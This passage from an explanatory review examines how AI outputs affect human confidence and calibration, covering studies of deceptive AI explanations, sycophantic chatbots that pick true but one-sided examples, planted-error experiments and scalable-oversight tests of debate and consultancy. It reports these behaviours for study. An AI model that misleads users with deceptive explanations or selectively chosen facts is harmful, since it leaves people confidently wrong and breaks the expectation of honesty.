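The evidence about wording is more likely to last. In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models justify the same answers at different lengths and with different levels of certainty. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, while the shortest were statements like "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The longer explanations raised people's confidence but not their AUROC, which was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

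The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. People's calibration error was between 0.11 and 0.23, lower than with ordinary explanations for every model, and their AUROC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs for "low" and "high" confidence that worked best on the same data, which probably makes the result look a little better than it is. The better wording did not make the model more accurate, and people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve either, because they knew too little to improve on the model's choice.

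### Confident wording across languages

The same wording can also affect people differently. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) told models to express certainty or uncertainty when answering exam questions, then counted how many strongly worded answers were wrong. Separately, they showed bilingual people difficult geography questions with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and had them choose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

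Rathi and colleagues multiplied the two rates to estimate how often someone would rely on a strongly worded answer that was wrong. For GPT-4o the figures were:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on exam questions | 81.0% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Strongly worded replies that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
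| Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o was slightly more accurate in Japanese than in French, and its strongly worded answers were wrong slightly less often. But people relied on such wording much more in Japanese, so the estimated risk was about a third higher. A developer who compared only accuracy would have thought French speakers were at greater risk.

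These estimates concern reliance, not confidence. They also combine errors measured on exam questions with reliance measured on geography questions, and assume that people would trust right and wrong answers equally. That assumption is uncertain because the participants never saw the answers.

### The same wrong verdict with an explanation

A more direct test keeps an AI's accuracy the same for everyone and changes only its explanations. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI then called each headline true or false, and was wrong about half the time. Some people saw only this verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. Everyone could then revise their ratings. For example, one false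 headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The explanation for calling it true described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

On a five-point scale, a wrong AI verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, more than 40% in each case. The verdicts were all wrong with or without explanations, so a test of the AI's accuracy would have shown no difference between the two conditions. Calibration error can't be calculated from these ratings, but any shift towards a wrong verdict made people's beliefs less accurate.

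People believed a false headline 0.35 points less when the explanation didn't logically support the verdict than when it did. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also tested 610 people on trivia, such as whether an aircraft's black box is black. Wrong verdicts alone had larger effects there (1.19 and 2.57 points), and adding explanations had no detectable further effect. The researchers suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and will believe a verdict without an explanation. If so, explanations do the most harm when people would otherwise doubt the verdict.

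A defender of accuracy could reply that these explanations contained extra falsehoods. If developers scored every claim in an output instead of only the verdict, they would find the invented bus tour. But they would still miss an output that misleads people without saying anything false.

### How true examples can mislead

Chatbots can mislead in this way by choosing examples that suit the user. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths prove that this can happen even to a perfectly rational user.

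Suppose a gardener thinks there is a 50% chance that a new fertiliser works. If it works, 75% of other gardeners' reports will be favourable, compared with 25% if it doesn't. She guesses whether it works, tells a chatbot her guess, and asks for a report.

1. The chatbot chooses a report as if her guess were true. If she guessed that the fertiliser works, it gives her a favourable report 75% of the time, whatever the truth is. It doesn't need to invent anything, because there are real reports of both kinds.
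2. She assumes that the chatbot picked the report at random. A favourable report is three times as likely if the fertiliser works, so it raises her belief that it works from 50% to 75%. An unfavourable one lowers it to 25%.
3. She is now 75% sure of one conclusion or the other. If the chatbot really had picked at random, 75% of gardeners in her position would be right, and they would be perfectly calibrated. But the reports follow the gardeners' guesses, half of which are wrong, so only 50% are right. On average they are 25 points overconfident.
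4. If the chatbot keeps choosing reports to fit her original guess, seven or eight of the first ten will typically support it. With seven, the odds are 3⁴ = 81 to 1, and with eight they are 3⁶ = 729 to 1. She will be about 99% sure or more, but gardeners like her will still be right only half the time.

The general proof works in the same way. Write p(h) for the user's belief in a hypothesis h before she sees an example d, and p(d | h) for the chance of that example if h is true. Her new belief follows from Bayes' rule:

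New belief in h = p(d | h) × p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) × p(h′)

The sum covers every hypothesis h′ she considers possible. Now imagine many users with the same beliefs, who choose their guesses in proportion to those beliefs. The chatbot generates examples from their guesses, so the share of users who see example d is also Σ p(d | h′) × p(h′). To find the average new belief, we multiply each new belief by the share of users who hold it and add up the results. The two sums cancel:

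Average new belief in h = Σ p(d | h) × p(h) = p(h)

The last sum is over the probabilities of every possible example, so it equals 1. The users' average belief therefore doesn't change, although each user becomes surer of her own guess. If the examples were drawn fairly from the world, the true hypothesis would predict them best, and users would eventually come to believe it.

The user's only mistake is to believe that the sample is fair. She doesn't need to be vain or biased.

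### A test with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

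| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default chatbot, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8, 10, 12 from the chatbot told to fit people's guesses and 2, 8, 14 from the one told to contradict them. Both sequences are true examples of the rule, so accuracy can't explain why the two chatbots had different effects. The default chatbot's results were close to those of the chatbot that fitted guesses. Another version flattered people but wasn't told which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Praise may therefore matter less here than the choice of examples.

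The 5.4-point rise in confidence with the default chatbot understates its harm. People who saw random examples became far less sure of their guesses, with good reason, because most of them still had the wrong rule. The default chatbot left people's confidence about 62 points higher than random examples did. Its main harm came from not showing people evidence that would have made them doubt their guesses.

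In the random group, 16% of people dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose examples fitted their guesses. This can't account for the result, because the random group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points if the missing people's confidence had not changed at all. However, the difference in discovery between fitting and contradicting examples was small enough to be due to chance. The puzzle was also short and abstract, and people may respond differently when a chatbot supports a belief they care about.

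### Simulated conversations with a truthful flatterer

In Batista and Griffiths' proof, the chatbot generates examples as if the user were right, so the examples may be false. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a chatbot that could choose only among true facts. They wanted to understand cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe after weeks of talking to a chatbot.

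The simulated user starts with a 50% belief in a claim such as "vaccines are safe". In each of 100 rounds she voices an opinion, and the surer she is of an opinion, the more often she voices it. The chatbot then finds two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood. An impartial chatbot mentions one of them at random, while a sycophantic one mentions a fact that supports her opinion if it found one.

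When a user voices the falsehood, an impartial chatbot gives her a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot gives her one whenever at least one of its two facts supports the falsehood, which is 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. Each supporting fact multiplies her odds in favour of the falsehood by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. This makes her more likely to voice it again, and the sycophantic chatbot then gives her more support.

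Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users ever became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but half did when the chatbot could invent facts and every reply was sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not remove it. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, significantly more users became sure of the falsehood than with the impartial chatbot.

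The researchers also simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was. These users were much harder to mislead, but a sycophantic chatbot still misled some of them. A sycophantic chatbot that stated only truths misled them more often than one that invented facts, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

This last result is weaker evidence of false confidence than it may seem. The warned users understand exactly how the chatbot works and are uncertain only about how sycophantic it is. Their beliefs are well calibrated when averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible, so a few of them were bound to make confident errors. The unwarned users do show false confidence, because they wrongly assume the chatbot is impartial. They also have no other source of information, whereas a real person can read a newspaper or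 ask a doctor.

### The case for accuracy

Measuring a model's accuracy takes much less work than measuring human confidence. Steyvers and colleagues could run two models on all 14,042 questions in a benchmark, but their two main experiments needed 301 people to cover about a thousand questions. They used a model to mark the trivia answers, and it agreed with human markers 97% of the time. A developer can repeat the test on every new version of a model, and anyone with the same questions and answer key should get much the same result. Measurements of human confidence also depend on who takes part and what they already know.

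Greater accuracy also protects people who can't judge an AI's answers, even if their judgment doesn't improve. When Rathi and colleagues tested models in English, 38% of the strongly worded answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, were wrong, compared with 11% for GPT-4o. If people rely on such answers equally often from both models, their chance of relying on a wrong one is 25.2% with Llama-3.1-8B and 7.5% with GPT-4o.

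People seem to consider a model's accuracy when they know it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which a model's stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust more than the confidence score on each prediction did.

An AI's accuracy also sets a mathematical limit on how overconfident people can be in its answers. Nobody can be more than 100% sure, so someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 70% of the time can be at most 30 percentage points overconfident. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the limit is 1 point.

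Developers can also extend accuracy tests to cover some kinds of sycophancy. They could tell a chatbot that the rule behind 2, 4, 6 is "increases by two" and score whether it points out that other rules fit too. Naveed and Fain's test, in which a simulated user pushed for wrong answers, is similar. Such a test would catch a chatbot that endorses a wrong guess, but it might miss one that only offers examples that fit the guess.

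### When trust rises faster than accuracy

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that making a model more accurate can backfire. People trust it more and check it less, so its remaining errors do more damage. Whether false confidence grows depends on whether confidence rises by more than accuracy does. Suppose an AI improves from 70% to 90% accuracy, and people accept all its answers:

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after |
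|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 20 points | 0 |
| 80% | 95% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 72% | 98% | 2 points | 8 points |

In the last row, people went from suitably cautious to almost certain, but they now hold 10 false beliefs per hundred answers instead of 30.

A more accurate model can leave people with more false beliefs if they check fewer of its answers. Suppose an AI gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong, and people check 80 at random and catch every error they check. On average, four errors get through. If a better version gets only 10 wrong but people check just 40 answers, six get through. People also do 40 fewer checks, though, which may be worth two extra mistakes if the questions are unimportant.

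The experiments by Jones and colleagues provide some evidence for both sides. In one, students had four discussions with the model and learned the correct answer after each. The model then argued against them on the last question. When it argued for a false answer, it persuaded 96% of students who had seen it be right every time, but only 71% of those who had seen it be right half the time. These groups had fewer than 25 students each, but the result is what *Beyond Accuracy* would predict.

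The overall pattern is more favourable to accuracy. Counting both true and false claims, the model persuaded 61% of students after being wrong all four times, 80% after being right half the time, and 95% after always being right. Trust rose by only 34 points as accuracy went from 0 to 100%, so excessive trust was a bigger problem with the worst model than with the best. When students received no feedback, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. If trust doesn't rise with accuracy at all, each extra point of accuracy should remove about a point of overconfidence.

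People can be seriously overconfident in an AI's answers on particular subjects even when its average accuracy is high. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 10 wrong, eight of them among 20 questions about a rare disease. Someone who is 97% sure of every answer is 2 points underconfident overall. On the rare disease, where the AI is right only 60% of the time, she is 37 points overconfident. Developers could find such subjects with accuracy tests alone, then measure human confidence, which is more expensive, only on those subjects.

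The mathematical limit also applies only to answers the AI gives. The gardener's chatbot never said whether the fertiliser works. It passed on only real reports, so every statement it made was accurate, yet gardeners who used it were 25 points overconfident after a single report. To discover the harm, its developer would have to ask gardeners what they had concluded and how sure they were.

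## How confidence changes when the AI is wrong

Simulations and hypothetical examples show how an AI could make people overconfident, but not how often it does. Few experiments have measured both confidence and accuracy in real people, with and without the AI. Their results range from a huge increase in overconfidence to a slight decrease, and much of the difference seems to come from how often the AI was wrong.

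### When the AI is almost always wrong

The film questions produced by far the largest increase. Marcoccia and colleagues used the same six questions in five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always answer "I don't know". In the first experiment, people could ask a live model each question. In the other four, they saw one of three answers the model had given earlier.

| Experiment | People | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI |
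|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| Stored answers, on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| Same, with confidence ratings | 812 | 17% | 1% |
| Same, without confidence ratings | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| Stored answers, shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% |

The percentages in the last three rows exclude people who could win or lose money on their answers. These people said "don't know" to 21–41% of the questions without the AI and 2–8% with it.

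These figures show that people became far more willing to answer, but someone can answer without being sure. Only the third experiment measured confidence. People said "don't know" less often there than in the other experiments, perhaps because rating their confidence encouraged them to guess.

Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so both have to cover the same answers. Confidence is averaged over all six questions, including any that a person declined to answer. Accuracy is each person's share of correct answers, but Marcoccia and colleagues do not state outright whether a "don't know" counts as an answer. If it does, people with neither the AI nor any payment were 29.6% confident and 27.6% right, so they were 2 points overconfident. If it doesn't, they were right on only about 22.8% of the six questions and were 7 points overconfident. People with the AI almost never said "don't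 know", so they were 66 points overconfident either way. The AI therefore added between 59 and 64 points of overconfidence.

Most people seem to have copied the AI's answers. They asked for its advice on 5.4 of the six questions on average. Two of the 18 stored answers contain a detail that the answer key accepts (a green turtle and a white football shirt), so someone who copied every answer could expect to get at most 11% right. People with the AI got 10% right.

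Having money at stake helped a little. People with access to the AI who also had money at stake asked for advice on 4.9 questions and got more answers right, but their confidence hardly fell. They were still 56 points overconfident, compared with 4 points for people who had money at stake but no AI.

This is false confidence, not just a few confident errors. But the researchers used only six questions, which they chose because the AI would get them wrong. The experiment shows how overconfident people can become when an AI is wrong, but not how often they ask it questions it gets wrong.

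### When the AI is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. A chatbot based on GPT-4o was available for most puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants could ignore it, and consulted it on about half of the puzzles.

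In the first experiment, 359 people worked in a laboratory and rated their overall confidence once, at the end. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, or about 51% overall. The chatbot was wrong half the time but still made people slightly more accurate. It raised their confidence more, from 65.3% to 77.0%, so their overconfidence rose from about 20 points to about 26.

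People's confidence barely depended on how often the chatbot had misled them. There were seven puzzles, and accuracy was 39.5 percentage points lower on those where the chatbot was wrong, so each extra wrong answer from the chatbot should have reduced a person's score by almost 6 points. It reduced their confidence by only about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

The third experiment gives more detail because its 450 participants rated their confidence after every answer. Each person also solved one randomly chosen puzzle without the chatbot as a baseline. With the chatbot, average confidence rose from 77.5% to 82.2%, and accuracy rose from 52.7% to about 56%. Overconfidence, the gap between the two, therefore rose by only about 1 point, too little to distinguish from no change.

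People were about equally confident whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong. This led to many confident errors, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot made people more overconfident on average. Their confidence was still somewhat informative, since an answer given with 10 points more confidence had about 22% higher odds of being right.

Shaw and Nave also tested whether people would do better with a reason to be careful. Some participants in the third experiment earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

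| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy with the chatbot available | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Accepted its right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected its wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |

The last two rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. Payment and feedback raised accuracy with the chatbot by almost 14 points without reliably changing confidence, so they probably reduced overconfidence by a similar amount. But accuracy without the chatbot rose even more, so much of the benefit came from people thinking harder about the puzzles. Shaw and Nave always gave payment and feedback together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Even with both, people who consulted the chatbot accepted 58% of its wrong answers.

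### When the AI makes its own mistakes

Other researchers have let people use an ordinary AI and waited for it to make mistakes. In an early study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people five security-related programming tasks. They randomly chose 33 to have access to an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. All 47 could search the web.

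People with the assistant wrote secure code less often than people without it on four of the five tasks. On one task, 36% of them wrote database code that an attacker could hijack by typing commands into a form, compared with 7% of the others. But on every task, they rated their code as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. Among people with the assistant, those who wrote insecure code also tended to trust the assistant more than those who wrote secure code did.

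In the study by Perry and colleagues, confidence and performance moved in opposite directions without any planted errors, which suggests that the false confidence was real. Its size can't be determined because participants gave ratings instead of probabilities. Only 14 people worked without the assistant, and the overall difference in security fell just short of statistical significance. The assistant also ran on Codex, which is now very old.

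Two larger studies used logical reasoning problems from the American Law School Admission Test. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had people solve 20 problems with GPT-4o, which got about 68% right on its own. People had to send it at least one message about each problem.

In the first study, 246 people using AI solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. In an earlier study, 3,543 people without AI solved an average of 9.5 of the same problems. A statistical model comparing the two groups suggested that people with AI were about twice as biased in judging their own scores. But different researchers recruited the groups at different times, so the AI may not have caused the difference.

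Fernandes and colleagues therefore recruited their own comparison group for the second study, which had 452 participants. They also promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Confidence in right answers | 77.6% | 86.0% |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 73.0% | 82.6% |
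| AUROC | 0.61 | 0.62 |

People with and without the AI both overestimated their scores by almost 4 problems. The AI raised estimates and scores by about the same amount, and didn't change how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

The ratings of individual answers are even more favourable to the AI. When confidence in right and wrong answers is weighted by how common each was, people without the AI were about 75% confident and 49% right, while people with it were about 85% confident and 67% right. People with the AI were therefore overconfident by about 18 points, compared with 27 for people without it. These figures are rough because people rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", and the midpoint may not have meant 50% to everyone. The researchers also excluded 43 of the 250 people without the AI but only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing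 too quickly, which may have affected the comparison.

The second study, which had the better baseline, shows that people were overconfident while using an AI, but not that the AI caused their overconfidence. It doesn't support the claims in two summaries of the research, which could mislead readers. The title of Aalto University's news article, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, attributes the overconfidence to AI. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, says that the gap between people's real and estimated performance widens with AI.

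Without the AI, people with low scores overestimated themselves much more than people with high scores did. The AI reduced this difference, perhaps because everyone who used it was relying on the same model. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more than those who reported less.

A newer experiment also found no clear harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test. On average, people without an AI assistant underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions, and people with only the standard assistant underestimated theirs by 0.53. The differences between the experiment's five groups were small enough to be due to chance. If the difference between these two groups was real, the assistant made people more confident but also better calibrated, because people without it were underconfident.

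### Was it reasonable to trust the AI?

The experiments that allow a comparison in percentage points follow a pattern:

| Experiment | AI's answers that were right | Overconfidence without AI | Overconfidence with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film questions, no payment | at most 11% | 2.0 | 65.9 | +63.9 |
| Film questions, payment | at most 11% | 4.3 | 56.2 | +51.9 |
| Puzzles, overall confidence | 50% | 19.5 | 25.8 | +6.3 |
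| Puzzles, each answer | 50% | 24.8 | 26.2 | +1.4 |
| Logic test, estimated score | 68% | 19.6 | 19.1 | −0.5 |
| Logic test, each answer | 68% | 26.7 | 18.3 | −8.4 |

Across these experiments, the more often the AI was right, the less overconfidence it added. The experiments also used different tasks and confidence questions, so the AI's accuracy may not explain the whole pattern. But critics of the experiments would expect this pattern, since planted errors can make even reasonable trust in a usually reliable chatbot look like overconfidence.

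Shaw and Nave accept part of this objection. They call uncritical reliance on an AI "cognitive surrender", but add that it is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better source can be the best choice. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design avoids the problem because the AI was nearly always wrong, so people's reliance on it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This argument fails because the participants didn't know that the AI was unreliable. Whether it made sense to trust it depends on what they knew at the time, and many had probably used chatbots that were usually right.

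The objection has two parts. The first, that people aren't to blame for trusting the AI, may be true but matters little for measuring harm, because a person who acts on a false belief can suffer even if she had good reason to hold it. The second, that planted errors exaggerate how overconfident people are in ordinary use, is a more serious problem for the proposal.

Shaw and Nave's first experiment gives a rough idea of how serious. People got 71.0% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If these rates and people's confidence stayed the same, a more accurate chatbot would have had the following effect:

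| Chatbot's answers that are right | People's accuracy | People's confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the real experiment) | 51% | 77% | 26 points |
| 70% | 59% | 77% | 18 points |
| 90% | 67% | 77% | 10 points |
| 100% | 71% | 77% | 6 points |

People without the chatbot were about 20 points overconfident, so a chatbot that was right more than about 66% of the time would have reduced overconfidence instead of increasing it. Confidence might rise if people saw fewer wrong answers, but even if it rose by 1 point for each wrong answer fewer, as the experiment suggests, overconfidence with a 90% accurate chatbot would be only about 13 points. A current chatbot would probably solve nearly all of these puzzles.

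The film questions raise the same problem. Marcoccia and colleagues used the model Step 3.5 Flash, and also put the questions to three leading models in July 2026. All three answered the question about Monica's car incorrectly, but they were often right about the rest. ChatGPT-5.5's answers match the answer key on five of the six questions, so someone who copied all six answers with 76% confidence would have been slightly underconfident.

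Even so, reasonable trust doesn't explain everything. People could have checked the chatbot's answers by solving the puzzles themselves, and those given payment and feedback rejected wrong answers about twice as often. Some of the others could presumably have spotted the same errors if they had tried.

It's harder to say whether the people who received feedback should have stopped trusting the chatbot. Suppose someone expects it to be right 90% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get nine answers out of ten right. She then sees it get three puzzles right and three wrong. That makes 12 right out of 16, so she should still expect it to be right 75% of the time. People who received payment and feedback got only 64% right on their own, so if she couldn't check an answer herself, it would still make sense for her to accept it.

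The better reply to the objection is that AIs do fail in ordinary use, and their failures cluster in certain subjects. The film experiment is good evidence of false confidence on one such subject, turtles. False confidence would matter a great deal if the subject were drug interactions. But the experiment doesn't show that people's overall calibration gets worse.

### An experiment that would settle it

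To find out whether AI worsens calibration in everyday use, researchers would need a large random sample of questions that people really ask, with known answers, and an AI whose mistakes are its own rather than planted by researchers. The sample has to be large because good models make few errors. If an AI is right 95% of the time, its measured accuracy will typically be off by about 5 percentage points by chance on 20 random questions, compared with about 0.7 points on 1,000. The questions could be divided among participants.

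Every participant should estimate the probability that a particular statement is true, then estimate it again after using the AI, using a search engine, or reconsidering the question without help. Participants should be assigned to these three groups at random. The search group is important because people who stop using a chatbot will usually look for the answer elsewhere, and wrong answers on the web might make them just as overconfident.

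A second experiment could test how well people's trust follows the AI's accuracy. Researchers would randomly assign people to an AI that was wrong 2%, 10% or 30% of the time, and let them use it for several weeks with as much feedback as they would normally get. If people's confidence fell as much as the AI's accuracy did, their trust would be reasonable, and the planted-error objection would be largely right. If people were equally sure of all three AIs, those with the worst one would be about 28 percentage points more overconfident than those with the best, assuming they accepted every answer.

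## Whether help with checking improves evaluators' calibration

People might trust an AI's wrong answers less if they had help checking them. Scalable oversight researchers have tested several kinds of help on people who can't verify an answer alone, and some recorded confidence as well as accuracy. The experiments that recorded both come close to using calibration as proposed, to choose between ways of presenting AI outputs.

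### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two experts argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable judge decides who is right. Supporters of debate hope that false claims are harder to defend when an opponent can expose them. In a consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person rates an AI that may be arguing for something false.

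In their experiment on science-fiction stories, the experts were mostly university debaters, who had the full text and could show the judge short quotations. Debate did better on both measures:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judges' accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Calibration error tends to be higher in smaller samples, but that probably explains no more than about 0.02 of the gap here.

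This experiment avoids two problems that affect many others. In 91% of debates, the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%, which was about right for someone choosing between two answers without having read the story. Judges therefore started out well calibrated, and any miscalibration at the end came from the session. They also took turns as experts, so they knew the rules. A reasonable belief that consultants are usually right therefore can't explain why a judge became too sure of a consultant's answer.

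However, judges who were 90–100% sure were overconfident in every version of the experiment, including the debates. Even in debates between people, judgements made with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Overconfidence may also have reduced accuracy, because judges decided when to end each debate. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, before the experts could respond to their latest reasoning.

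When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy in accuracy and nearly all of its advantage in calibration. One reason is that GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Consultancy with a more persuasive AI might therefore produce results closer to those with human consultants.

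### Debates between more persuasive models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one a second copy rated most persuasive. People judging debates about similar stories were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for those judging consultancies and 60% for those who saw no arguments. Judges also had lower (better) Brier scores in debates than in consultancies.

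Judges of these debates were underconfident, unlike the most confident judges in the earlier experiment. Keeping only judgements made with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. The discarded judgements must have been right about 77% of the time, although judges had given all of them less than 75% confidence. Some of the underconfidence may come from the confidence scale, which stopped at 95%.

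Khan and colleagues also tested arguments of varying persuasiveness on AI judges. The judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Persuasive outputs may therefore be safer when someone equally persuasive argues the other side. But the debaters could use quotations that software had checked against the story. AI judges were less accurate without these checked quotations, and many real questions have no agreed source to check quotations against.

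### What accuracy alone would have hidden

Accuracy alone would have been enough to choose debate over consultancy in the experiments where debate clearly did better, but it would have shown much less about how harmful consultancy can be.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, with help from GPT-4o. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. They gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each of 896 sessions.

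| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Consultancy lowered judges' accuracy only slightly but worsened their Brier score much more, raising it by 0.069. After a consultancy, their score was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying "50%" every time. The drop in accuracy raised the uncertainty part of the score by only 0.003, so almost all of the increase came from confidence that matched accuracy less well or did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

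Average accuracy barely moved because good and bad changes nearly cancelled out. Consultants with the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, and consultants with the wrong answer persuaded 51% of the judges who had started out right. Changes in confidence didn't cancel out in the same way. Judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after a consultancy became about 20 points more confident, twice the increase among similar judges after a debate. Debate still left judges overconfident when their confidence was above 80%.

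*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. People chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of each started with a false general belief about the topic.

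| | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58% | 68% | 57% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Overconfidence | 17 points | 10 points | 6 points | 24 points |

Debate and consultancy both made people more confident, but only debate made them more accurate. Consultancy raised confidence by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly, so overconfidence rose by about 18 points. Debate reduced overconfidence by about 6 points. The two changes in overconfidence differ by about 25 points in favour of debate, but the final accuracies differ by only 9 points, which could be due to chance with fewer than 100 people in each group.

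These overconfidence figures are rough. The scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so someone guessing might have chosen 0 instead of 50. The debate group also started with unusually low accuracy, which left more room to improve. But both groups used the same scale, and the rise in overconfidence after consultancy doesn't depend on the debate group's starting point.

Evaluators can still be overconfident after judging a debate. In Carro and colleagues' study, among everyone who judged a debate on the same question they were later asked about, including people who went on to discuss it in groups, those who were at least 85% confident were right only 75% of the time. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. One side used deliberate rhetorical tricks in most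 of the debates, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

### When accuracy and the Brier score disagree

Consultants in these experiments were wrong half the time, far more often than a good chatbot is on ordinary questions. Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic case, in which people knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a probability, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, then gave another probability. The model's own answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Before the discussion, half the participants also read arguments the model had written for each answer, much like a one-round debate.

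| | Discussion only | Arguments for both answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Brier score | 0.329 | 0.376 |

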